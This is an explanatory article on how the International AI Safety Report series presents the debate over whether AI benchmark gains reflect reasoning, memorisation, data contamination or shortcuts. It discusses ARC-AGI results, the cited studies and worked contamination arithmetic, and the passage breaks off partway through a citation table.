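# Reasoning or memorisation: how the International AI Safety Report presents the dispute over AI benchmark gains

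## The report series and the question in dispute

The International AI Safety Report is a series of reviews of scientific research on general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, from summarising documents to writing computer code. Governments agreed to support it in November 2023 at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The series covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage those risks. The dispute over reasoning and memorisation is about what the systems can do.

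Evidence about what AI can do comes largely from test scores, which have climbed quickly. The October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very difficult. Models from early 2024 answered fewer than 5% correctly, and by August 2025 the best models answered about 26%. Researchers disagree about what such a rise means. Models may have become better at working through problems they have not seen before, or they may have absorbed so much text, perhaps including some of the test questions, that they recognise more of what testers ask.

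### Who writes the report, and on what terms

Bengio asked the UK government to give the scientists who write the report complete independence, and it agreed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how the work is divided for the second full edition. The Chair has ultimate responsibility. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and a group of chapter leads work under the Chair with a team of more than 30, and together they decide what goes in. The Expert Advisory Panel, whose members come from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives only technical feedback on the content. A US Commerce Department official sat on the panel for the first two editions, but the list of countries for 2026 does not include the United States.

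Drafts go through two rounds of comment. Outside specialists read the early versions, and then the panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society read a consolidated draft. The industry reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which built many of the models whose scores are at issue. The writers decide which comments to adopt, so reviewers can object to a sentence but cannot remove it. This arrangement probably favours wording that people with differing views can accept, although the published process does not require consensus.

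No edition recommends policies. Bengio and colleagues say the reports aim to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts before the evidence is available may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to harm. The meaning of test scores bears directly on that choice, because some dangers are further off than they look if the scores overstate ability, but if sceptics are explaining away real ability, the dangers are nearer than they believe.

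The series is also consistently cautious. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) explains that a scientific consensus on the risks of advanced AI is still forming, so in many cases it offers a snapshot of agreement or disagreement instead of a confident view. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) repeats this policy almost word for word. The series' indecision about reasoning may therefore reflect the state of the research, or it may partly reflect how these reports handle any contested subject.

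Both of those editions accept sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves faster than journals. They list the signs of quality that the writers looked for instead: original work, fair treatment of earlier literature and possible objections, a clear account of methods and their limits, and influence among scientists. These criteria matter in the dispute because much of the research on whether models reason circulates as preprints.

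An asterisk in the reference list marks work that comes from AI companies. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio applies it to anything a for-profit AI company published and to preprints on which at least half the authors work for one. The 2026 edition raises the threshold to more than half, so a preprint with an even split of authors would have carried the mark in 2025 but not in 2026. The asterisk indicates only affiliation, not whether a company is praising its own product. It sometimes marks a developer's technical report, but in the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues also attach it to two of the studies they cite as grounds for doubting that models reason.

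### The editions

The interim report appeared in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul, with 75 contributing experts. The first full report followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. It had 96 contributing experts and covered evidence published before 5 December 2024. In the weeks between writing and publication, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note at the front saying that AI had gained capabilities since the contributors finished writing.

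Shorter publications called Key Updates keep the series current between yearly reports. In the foreword to the first, published in October 2025, Bengio writes that significant changes can now happen within months or even weeks, too fast for a yearly report. That update covers capabilities and their implications for risk, and it contains the series' most direct discussion of whether models reason. A Second Key Update, published in November 2025, covers safeguards.

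The second full report came out in February 2026, before a summit in India, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Its writers narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise from the most capable systems. They dropped several subjects from the 2025 edition, including bias, privacy and copyright, but kept the account of capabilities. The report draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it includes no results from 2026, which is a serious limitation because the field changes quickly.

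### Benchmarks, reasoning models and chains of thought

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU, for example, consists of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. In the February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues write that leading models score above 90% on MMLU and above 80% on GPQA. Because the questions stay the same, researchers can use them to compare different systems, or last year's model with this year's. But once a fixed set of questions is public, it can spread across the internet and end up in the training data that developers collect there.

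Much of the recent rise in scores comes from reasoning models. Developers first pre-train these, like earlier models, on vast amounts of text and other material, from which the models learn general patterns. Earlier models then answered questions immediately by producing the most likely continuation. To make a reasoning model, developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. This works well for mathematics and computer code because a program can check the answers. Over many attempts, the model learns to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. With more computing power when answering, it can write a longer chain and compare several ways to solve the problem.

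Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark that starts high up, gets ground, and ends by drowning. A system without a chain of thought answered that it was a sugar cube, then justified that answer clue by clue. A reasoning system went through the clues first, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean, the correct answer. Its working was not entirely orderly, since it described the pencil and the candle as seeming to fit well just before it settled on coffee.

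Reading a model's chain of thought does not settle the dispute, because it is an unreliable record of how the model found its answer. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which the steps a model wrote down did not always match the process behind its answer. They also state in a footnote that they use "reasoning" for an observable change in how models handle questions, and leave open whether it is reasoning in any deeper sense. Experiments may never answer that deeper question, but they can address the narrower one of whether a high score will hold up on problems that are new to the model.

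### Four explanations of a higher score

When a new model does better on a benchmark than the model before it, one explanation is that it generalises, meaning it solves problems that differ in relevant ways from those in its training data. In that case, the benchmark has measured what its makers intended.

A second is memorisation, in which the model produces an answer by recalling training text instead of working it out. This can happen even if no test has leaked. The proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers appears in thousands of textbooks, so a model that reproduces it may only be reciting it.

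Data contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own questions or answers in the training data. People often confuse it with memorisation, which concerns how the model arrives at an answer. Either can occur without the other. A model might be trained on a test question once, among trillions of words, and retain nothing of it. In the glossary to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues include the harm in their definition of contamination, describing it as a problem that leads to inflated scores. It helps to separate contamination from its effect, because a leaked question adds nothing to the score if the model would have answered it correctly anyway.

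The last explanation is a shortcut, a surface feature of the task that yields the right answer without the ability the task is meant to test. In a multiple-choice exam, for example, the correct option may tend to be the longest because the exam writers wanted it to be precise. A model that has learned this pattern will do well by choosing long options, without having memorised any answers and even if the exam never leaked.

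The October 2025 update uses a looser term, "pattern-matching", for solving problems by their resemblance to familiar ones, and contrasts it with "true" reasoning. The term covers both memorisation and shortcuts without distinguishing them. It also overlaps with generalisation, since a student who recognises that an unfamiliar equation can be rewritten as a quadratic is matching a pattern too.

All four explanations can be true of one model on one benchmark. The model may recall some answers, guess others from the length of the options, and work out the rest. The explanations can also combine within a single question, as when a model recalls a standard theorem and then applies it in a way that no textbook does, which mathematicians also do. So a study that finds some memorisation has not shown that the model cannot generalise, and the published score may be unsound even if the model generalises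 to some extent. The important question is how much of a gain each explanation accounts for.

Researchers try to distinguish reasoning from memorisation by changing the questions. In a perturbation test, they alter a known question in ways that should not affect the ability to solve it, such as changing the names or phrasing, and compare the scores. They can also use unseen problems, which were not public or had not been solved when the developer trained the model, or harder problems of the same type. The table gives the result to expect under each explanation, based on the definitions alone and not on experiments.

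| Explanation | Same questions, reworded | New questions of equal difficulty | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Score holds | Score holds | Score falls as difficulty rises; more computing time may help |
| Memorisation | Falls if the model recalled the wording; holds if it recalled the fact or method | Falls wherever the training text has no close match | Depends on how common a problem is in print more than on how hard it is |
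| Contamination | Falls on leaked questions, perhaps only part of the way | Falls to the level of the clean questions | Falls, except on hard questions that also leaked |
| Shortcut | Holds if the surface feature survives | Holds if the new questions share the feature | Falls once the feature no longer points to the right answer |

New questions are the best way to separate contamination from generalisation, provided they really are new and no harder than the old ones. They are less effective at detecting shortcuts, because if the same people write the replacement exam, they will probably keep making the correct option the longest.

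Results on harder questions are the most difficult to interpret, because every row of the table allows for a fall in accuracy. Even a steep fall is compatible with a sound general method. A model might carry out each step of a procedure correctly 99% of the time, make its errors independently, and never check its work. It would complete a 10-step problem about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), a 100-step problem about 37% of the time, and a 500-step problem less than 1% of the time. This looks like a collapse on a graph, but the model used the same method throughout. To tell such a model from one that never had a method, a researcher would have to look at where the errors occur and whether checking the work removes them.

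Two other terms from the series often come up in the same argument but describe different things. A system with "jagged" capabilities does well on some hard tasks but fails at simpler ones. For example, it may answer expert-level science questions and then miscount the objects in a picture. One would expect this uneven profile if the model had memorised the science, but also if it generalised well in one domain and badly in another. The "evaluation gap" is the difference between results in tests and performance in real use. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI agent, a system that acts on a computer with little supervision, which failed a whole task because a website showed a pop-up advertisement. A model could generalise perfectly from one exam to the next and still fail at such work, because exams don't include interruptions like this. Poor results in the workplace are therefore weak evidence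 that a model memorised its exam answers.

### A worked example of contamination

Contamination is the easiest of the four explanations to put into numbers. For example, a model might take a test of 200 questions, 60 of which leaked into its training data. If it gets 95% of the leaked questions right (57) and 60% of the other 140 (84), its published score is 141 out of 200, or 70.5%. If the leaked questions were no easier than the others to begin with, it would score 60% on a clean test.

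The inflation is the share of questions that leaked multiplied by the model's advantage on them. Here it is 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points. The model got 57 of the 60 leaked questions right, but at its ordinary rate of 60% it would have got 36 right anyway, so the leak added 21 correct answers. A leak of 30% of a benchmark therefore would not mean that 30% of the score was false. For a model that already gets 90% of clean questions right, the same leak would add at most three points.

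Contamination can inflate an apparent gain by a larger proportion than it inflates the score. Suppose the previous model had not been trained on any of the questions and scored 50%. The published improvement is then 20.5 points but the real one is 10, so about half of the apparent progress came from the leak. If the earlier model's score had been raised by the same amount, both scores would be too high but the difference between them would be roughly right. Contamination therefore explains a rise only if more questions leaked into the newer model's training data, or if the leaked questions raised its score more.

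Anyone who knew which 60 of the 200 questions had leaked could leave them out and recalculate the score, but outsiders seldom know. In the February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues note that most developers neither track contamination nor disclose it. A researcher without access to the training data might therefore reword all 200 questions and see how far the score drops.

The drop is likely to understate the effect of contamination, because a model that has seen a question together with its solution may still recognise the problem under new wording. If accuracy on the leaked questions falls from 95% to 80% after rewording, and accuracy on the rest stays at 60%, the model gets 48 leaked questions and 84 others right, for a score of 66%. The researcher sees a fall of 4.5 points and may conclude that contamination was a minor problem. But contamination had inflated the original score by 10.5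 points, and 6 of those points remain in the reworded score. Changing the numbers in a question as well as the words would catch a model that had stored the final answer, but it would miss one that had stored the method.

Rewording can also mislead in the other direction. New phrasing may be clumsier than the original, or new numbers may make the arithmetic longer, so that even a model that saw no leaked questions will lose marks. If this lowers the model's score by three points on every kind of question, the reworded score is 63%, and the visible fall of 7.5 points reflects both contamination and added difficulty. A sensible check is to give both versions to people, or to a model whose developer finished training it before the test existed. If they also lose three points, the rewording accounts for that part of the fall.

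Writing 200 new questions avoids the problem of recognition but introduces some uncertainty. It is hard to guarantee that the new questions match the old ones in difficulty, and 200 is a small sample. A model whose true rate is 60% would score between about 53% and 67% nineteen times out of twenty, through luck in the choice of questions alone. At the upper end of that range, most of the 10.5 points of inflation would go unnoticed.

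## The first two editions, May 2024 and January 2025

The strongest models in May 2024 were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. No company had yet released a reasoning model, but benchmark scores were already rising quickly. On MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, researchers first measured GPT-4 at 42.5%. As Bengio records in the interim report, others later reached 84.3% with the same model, close to the score of expert human testers, by letting it write and run code to check its own answers.

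### Memorised patterns in May 2024

In the capabilities chapter of the interim report, Bengio writes that experts debate whether benchmarks capture "true generalisation and meaningful understanding", and cites a critique of benchmark design by McIntosh and colleagues (2024). He then makes a stronger claim. Leading models do surprisingly badly on certain tests, which he takes as a sign that they "partly or fully rely on memorising patterns" instead of reasoning robustly. In support, he cites *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* by Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), and a preprint by Srivastava and colleagues (2024) that tests models on altered mathematics problems.

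The report then describes contamination, in which developers had accidentally trained some models on benchmark solutions, producing high scores "despite the absence of the actual capability". It cites Deng and colleagues (2023), who tested whether models could fill in a hidden answer option, and Sainz and colleagues (2023), whose position paper urged researchers to measure contamination. The quoted phrase is too strong, because a model that has seen a solution might have been able to solve the problem without it.

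Elsewhere in the chapter, Bengio describes researchers as divided over whether models genuinely reason, but also reports, without a citation, "a general consensus" that they fall short of human-level reasoning. There is also some evidence for genuine reasoning. Claude 3 came close to graduate-level experts on the science benchmark GPQA. The benchmark's questions were written after Anthropic had initially trained the model, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

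The official summary mentions the dispute only in connection with causal reasoning, which means working out what would happen if something changed, rather than noticing that two things tend to occur together. Text often mentions umbrellas alongside wet streets, but a model needs more than that association to conclude that banning umbrellas would not keep the streets dry. Bengio writes that whether larger models had made progress on such problems "is debated among researchers".

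The sources for the sceptical side of this debate are mostly old. For the claim that deep learning lacks causal reasoning, Bengio cites *The Book of Why* by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, published in 2018, before GPT-2. For the related claims about common sense and models of the world, he cites, among others, a 2018 lecture by Yann LeCun and a 2021 paper by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. These are arguments about what deep learning can achieve in principle. They may have been right, but without experiments on the models of 2024, they could not show whether scaling had helped since.

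Some researchers were more optimistic and thought that past progress had included real advances in understanding and reasoning. Bengio cites *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), of which he is the first author, for this view. He adds that the two views are "not necessarily incompatible", because models could reason less well than most people and still improve with each generation.

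### The studies behind the 2024 wording

The capabilities chapter cites the study by Mitchell and colleagues at least six times, more than any other evidence for the sceptical view. It uses the study to support claims that models memorise patterns, lack deep concepts, perform unevenly, cope badly with novelty and rely too much on superficial similarities. The study used ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a grid changing according to an unstated rule and must apply that rule to a new grid. The puzzles are simple and grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Someone who understands a concept should be able to solve most of the puzzles in its group.

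GPT-4 solved 33% of the puzzles when it received the grids as text, while people solved 91%. Mitchell and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, on especially simple puzzles. It solved about a quarter of them, fewer than the text-only model did. This weakens the argument that GPT-4 failed only because it had to read a picture as rows of numbers.

The result was strong evidence that GPT-4 was bad at these puzzles but weaker evidence that it relied on memorisation, because models that reason poorly and models that only recall will both fail new puzzles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a large gap in basic abstract reasoning remained between people and the best AI systems, a narrower claim than the one Bengio cites them for.

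The other study cited for the sentence, by Srivastava and colleagues, tests for memorisation more directly. They turned problems from MATH into small programs that generate the same problem with new numbers, and compared each model's accuracy on the original and generated versions. The models lost between 58% and 80% of their original accuracy. With a 58% loss, a model that had solved 40% of the original problems would solve about 17% of the new ones. Srivastava and colleagues said that better prompting would probably narrow the gap. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which could explain some of the loss.

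A third study, *Faith and Fate* by Dziri and colleagues (2023), examines how models fail. Bengio cites it for the claim that the Transformer, the design behind most current models, is limited in principle on tasks that require combining many steps. Dziri and colleagues broke tasks such as long multiplication into small operations and checked which ones went wrong. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and almost never succeeded with five-digit numbers. Taken alone, that decline could come from small errors accumulating over a longer calculation.

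Dziri and colleagues therefore trained a version of GPT-3 on multiplication problems up to a certain size. It did almost perfectly on those sizes but failed on larger ones. When it answered correctly, it had usually seen much of the underlying calculation during training. This is good evidence that, at least in this setting, the model had learned pieces of worked problems instead of a general procedure. Bengio cautions that it was unclear how much the theoretical limits mattered in practice, and GPT-4 could already avoid this limit by using a calculator.

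Two other findings in the chapter concern recall. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity child when given the parent only 33% of the time. The models they studied could make the reversal if the fact was in the prompt, so the problem seems to lie more in how training stores facts than in the logic. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) found that larger models did worse when asked for a well-known phrase with a new ending, because they were more likely to reproduce the familiar one. Bengio notes that some declines of this kind reverse at still larger sizes.

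Together, these studies justified doubts about the models of 2023 and early 2024, but they did not establish how much of the rise in benchmark scores came from memorisation. Most tested each model at one point in time, and explaining a rise requires comparing models over time.

### The changes in January 2025

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, before the first full edition came out. Bengio and colleagues report that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rose from 33% with GPT-4 in June 2023 to 49% with GPT-4o in May 2024 and 70% with o1-preview in September 2024. On MATH, o1 reached 94.8%. The capabilities chapter keeps much of the interim report's discussion of memorisation, with several changes.

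| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected weaknesses | They indicate that models partly or fully rely on memorised patterns | Some researchers hypothesise that models do so |
| Training on test answers | High scores without the actual capability | High scores from models that cannot do the task well in real-world contexts |
| Success without memorised answers | One sentence, on Claude 3 and GPQA | A separate paragraph, covering mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles |
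| Comparison with people | General consensus that models fall short of human-level reasoning | No such statement; strengths and weaknesses differ from those of people |
| Limits that scaling may not remove, in the summary | Causal reasoning | Acting in the physical world and completing long computer tasks |
| What most experts agree AI cannot do | Useful household robotics, reliable avoidance of falsehoods, entirely novel complex ideas | Useful household robotics, consistent avoidance of falsehoods, long independent projects |

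The first change matters most for this dispute. Bengio and colleagues still cite Mitchell and Srivastava for the claim about memorised patterns, but now present it as a hypothesis that some researchers hold. The two studies were no weaker than before, but other evidence had appeared, and the writers seem to have recognised that the studies allowed more than one explanation.

The new paragraph on success without memorisation also contains the clearest statement of principle in either edition. Bengio and colleagues write that finding memorisation "does not imply the absence of more advanced processes like reasoning", because both can exist in the same model. They then mention systems that reached medal level at the International Olympiads in mathematics and computer science, where the contest problems were new.

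The chapter omits an important qualification to the computer science result. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that a version of o1 placed at the 49th percentile of human contestants under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. It passed the gold medal threshold only when OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. Its best result therefore came from a much more generous test than the human contestants took, though this does not suggest that it had memorised the solutions.

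Causal reasoning is less prominent in the January 2025 edition. The body of the chapter still reports critics' view that models lack it, but the summary no longer mentions it. The summary instead raises doubts about reliability, such as whether a system can finish a long task on a computer. The new citations don't settle whether models can reason causally. The writers may simply have thought that reliability was more useful to policymakers, who can observe whether a system finishes a job.

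The 2025 edition also adds several studies on the sceptical side. McCoy and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. In a follow-up, McCoy and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better overall but was still more accurate when the answer was probable. One would expect this result from a model that can follow a procedure but is also influenced by how likely the text is.

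Hosseini and colleagues (2024) chained pairs of primary-school mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A model that solves 90% of the first problems and 90% of the second problems when they stand alone should get 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the pairs right. Many models scored well below their predicted figure. Accumulating errors cannot explain the shortfall, because the prediction already includes them. Hosseini and colleagues also ruled out leaked test questions, and attributed the shortfall to distraction by the extra text and poor reasoning on the second problem. The study is therefore evidence of poor reasoning, but it does not suggest that the models had memorised the test.

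Bengio and colleagues also cite GSM-Symbolic, a paper that tested language models on reworded school problems and claimed that they "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning". They add that expert opinion on this is mixed. The 2025 edition therefore leaves the question more open than the interim report did, although it lists more documented failures.

### The Chair's note on o3

In a note added to the January edition, Bengio writes that o3 performed significantly better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning. On one "key abstract reasoning test", he reports a breakthrough that many experts, himself included, "thought was out of reach until recently". The accompanying chart identifies this test as ARC-AGI and also includes FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

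Bengio's conclusions in the note are cautious. He writes that the results suggest that using more computing power when answering "may help overcome previous limitations", and points out that nobody outside OpenAI had information about o3's performance in real use. The note does not mention memorisation or claim that o3 reasons as people do. The writers added marks beside several of the main findings to direct readers to the note, but left the findings unchanged.

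The main text had already counted ARC-AGI among the tests on which AI systems did well without memorised solutions, whereas the note described it as a recent surprise. Both descriptions are defensible, since specialised programs had made progress on the benchmark before o3, while general-purpose models had not.

### How ARC-AGI works

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and in each pair the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. In a simple puzzle, each input might contain several shapes and each output only the largest. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

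Chollet designed the puzzles to resist memorisation. Each has its own rule, so knowing the answer to one helps little with the next, and the organisers keep some puzzles off the internet. By contrast, someone who has read enough textbooks could answer many MMLU questions from memory.

ARC-AGI scores had barely moved while scores on other benchmarks approached their maximum. Chollet said that it took four years to get from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024). Over roughly the same period, scores on MATH rose from about 5% to above 90%. This contrast was one of the sceptics' best arguments because it suggested that scaling improved scores mainly where training data could help. ConceptARC, which is central to much of the interim report's discussion, uses the same kind of puzzle as ARC-AGI. A large gain on ARC-AGI therefore undermined the most important example in the case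 for memorisation.

### What o3 scored, and at what cost

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It tested o3 on its semi-private set of 100 puzzles, which are not on the internet but which it shows to commercial models during testing. The model scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000 and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

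In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison reports that o3's cheaper configuration scored 82.8% on the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set and cost $6,677, or about $17 per puzzle. The expensive configuration scored 91.5%, but OpenAI did not disclose its price. If the cost rose in line with computing power, that run would have cost about $1.15 million, or roughly $33,000 for each of the 35 or so additional puzzles it solved. A person can solve most of these puzzles in a few minutes, so o3 was very inefficient even when its answers were correct.

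In both configurations, o3 scored higher on the public puzzles than on the semi-private ones, by 7.1 and 4.0 points. Some public puzzles may have leaked into the training data, but chance could also produce gaps of this size, since one of the sets has only 100 puzzles. Even if leaks caused the whole gap, they would account for a small part of the rise from 5% to 75.7%.

The more serious objection was that OpenAI had trained o3 on puzzles from the benchmark's public training set. ARC Prize disclosed this, and OpenAI said it had used about three-quarters of the set. The rules allowed this because Chollet had published the set for training, and it did not give o3 the answers to the semi-private test. But it could have taught the model the format and the kinds of rule that puzzle writers favour. As far as anyone knew, GPT-4o had not been trained this way, so the jump from its 5% could partly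 reflect the difference in training. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, and the Chair's note mentions neither the training nor the cost.

OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025 and told ARC Prize that it had not trained this version on the benchmark's puzzles. On the semi-private set, ARC Prize measured 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. Both scores are far below the earlier version's 75.7%, but the released version also used less computing power and had been adapted for chat, so training on the puzzles cannot explain the whole difference. It also cannot explain the released version's 53%, which was about ten times GPT-4o's score. The evidence supports a real improvement on new puzzles, though a smaller one than the 75.7% score suggested.

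Chollet pointed out that combinations of earlier entries could already score above 81% on the benchmark, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* (2024). Many of those entries searched through large numbers of candidate rules by brute force, so a high score on the first version could come from methods that few people would call abstract reasoning.

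### Right answers from the wrong rule

ARC-AGI's design protects well against memorised answers but less well against shortcuts. Suppose the largest shape is also red in every example of the "largest shape" puzzle. Keeping the red shape is then a rule that fits all the examples. If the largest shape in the test is also red, a solver who uses this rule will score the same as one who keeps the largest shape.

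In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues investigated this possibility by returning to ConceptARC with three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model to produce the output grid and state the rule in words, and they collected rules from people as well. They then classified every rule by hand as correct and intended, correct but unintended, or incorrect. Unintended rules worked for the examples but didn't use the concept that the puzzle was about.

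When the grids were presented as text, the best models' outputs were as accurate as people's, a striking change from 2023, when GPT-4 solved a third of the puzzles. But the models' rules relied on surface features more often than people's did, and expressed the intended concept less often. The text format may encourage this because it represents colours as whole numbers. A model can base a rule on one number being larger than another, an order that a person looking at red and blue squares wouldn't see.

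The models' accuracy fell sharply when the grids were presented as images, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to produce the right output. Beger and colleagues therefore concluded that judging by accuracy alone can overestimate the models' abstract reasoning in text and underestimate it in images.

This is better evidence about shortcuts than a score, but it assumes that the stated rules are the ones the models used. A model may find its answer in one way and describe another, as people also do. The "intended" rule is the one the puzzle's author had in mind. A different rule that fits all the examples is not a logical error, and it produces a wrong answer only in a new case where the two rules differ. A stronger test would give the models extra grids on which the shortcut and the intended rule lead to different answers.

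In 2024, Bengio could cite Mitchell's work to suggest that models failed at abstraction because they memorised. By late 2025, Mitchell's group was studying models that succeeded, and the question had become whether those models had found the right concept.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

In 2025, ARC Prize introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, which it describes as adding symbols that the solver must interpret, several rules that work together, and tasks that require deeper abstraction. When o3's first results came out, Maginative reported an expectation that o3 might score below 30% on the new version, while a smart person would still score above 95%. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet and colleagues (May 2025) gave o3's score as 3%.

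That result counted strongly against treating 87.5% as proof of general abstract reasoning, but o3's 3% did not reflect a permanent limit of language models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the static grids with interactive environments that resemble simple video games, in which the player has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that, at launch, people could solve all the environments and leading models scored below 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard test setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026).

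GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on this version with the standard setup, which is lower than Fable 5.2's comparable score. It scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, in a run that ARC Prize verified. The difference of almost 30 points comes from the setup, so the lower score cannot be a pure measure of how well the model reasons. The higher score shows what the model can do with suitable support, but it is not a fair basis for ranking it against a model that had no such support.

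Developers have had two rounds of practice with ARC-style puzzles and may well train their models on similar games, which could explain part of the rise on each version. This explanation is much less convincing for finding hidden rules in unfamiliar environments than it was for answering exam questions, because a model still has to work out each new environment as it plays.

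## How the October 2025 update states the debate

In January 2025, reasoning models were so new that Bengio had to add the most striking results in a note. By October they were the main subject of the first Key Update. Bengio and colleagues report that several models had solved five of the six problems at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, and that scores had also risen on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a competition-level mathematics test. Their next paragraph, six sentences long, discusses whether the gains reflect reasoning and mixes findings from studies with their own conclusions.

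### The debate paragraph

Bengio and colleagues begin by stating, without a citation, that there is debate over how far recent improvements "reflect genuine reasoning ability", given the limitations of both the models and the tests. They rightly treat this as a question of degree, but in this paragraph they give only reasons for doubt and don't explain why some researchers disagree with the sceptics.

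The first example is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study that tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. Above a certain complexity, the models could not solve the puzzles, even with enough computing power. Bengio and colleagues then write that the models' success "may rely on sophisticated pattern-matching" instead of "true" reasoning. They cite the study after this conclusion, so a reader would naturally assume that the conclusion was the study's own.

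In their introduction, Shojaee and colleagues mention pattern matching only as a question, asking whether these models reason in a way that generalises or match patterns. They conclude that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". This strong claim does not explain how the models solved the puzzles they got right. The update's writers supply that explanation themselves, hedged with "suggests" and "may".

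They add that GSM-Symbolic reinforces this interpretation, because scores fell by as much as 65% when the questions were rephrased. Rewording tests for memorisation, but Mirzadeh and colleagues released GSM-Symbolic in October 2024, only a month after o1-preview came out, so it is weak evidence about the reasoning models of 2025. Four of its six authors also worked on *The Illusion of Thinking*, so it is not fully independent support. When Bengio cited GSM-Symbolic in the January edition, he added that expert opinion was mixed, but the update omits this qualification.

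The next sentence, which has no citation, describes inefficiencies in the models' written steps, such as settling early on a wrong answer. It closely matches a finding of Shojaee and colleagues, so it probably comes from the same study as the first piece of evidence and is not a separate third piece. They also found that on moderately hard puzzles, the models reached the right solution only after exploring many wrong ones, which is also inefficient but looks more like searching for an answer than remembering one.

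The paragraph ends with studies showing that leading models are much worse than people at simple spatial tasks and sometimes reach correct answers through flawed logic. The spatial failures reveal a weakness, but they don't show how a model solves an algebra problem. The flawed logic is more relevant to the debate, because a model could use it and still get full marks on a benchmark that checks only final answers.

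Bengio and colleagues then name two "important open questions": whether "these flaws" will limit the models' practical usefulness, and when or whether new techniques will fix them. The first question shifts the subject from reasoning to usefulness, and a model could be useful without reasoning in any deep sense. The phrase "these flaws" also implies that the flaws are established. That is fair for failures researchers have measured, but pattern-matching was only a possible interpretation of those failures.

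The remedies also concern usefulness. The update cites eight references for them, including work on systems in which a separate program checks each step of a model's mathematical proof. Such a program can confirm that a proof is correct however the model found it, so its check does not show whether the model reasoned.

### The citations on each side

Besides the two Apple studies, the sceptical works cited are a test of GPT-5's spatial abilities by Cai and colleagues (2025) and papers on mathematical reasoning by Boye and Moell (2025) and Asperti and colleagues (2025). As evidence of the improvements, Bengio and colleagues cite a news report in *Nature* by Castelvecchi, the paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam, technical reports by DeepSeek and Google on their own models, and a survey by Yan and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues also claim that better mathematical reasoning helps in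 other areas, such as verifying safety-critical software, citing a survey by Xu and colleagues and a position paper by Yang and colleagues.

The table gives each work's number in the update's reference list, where an asterisk marks work from AI companies.

| Side | Work | Reference | What the update cites it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Shojaee and colleagues | 33* | Failure above a certain complexity; possible pattern-matching |
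| Sceptical | GSM-Symbolic | 34* | Lower scores on rephrased questions |
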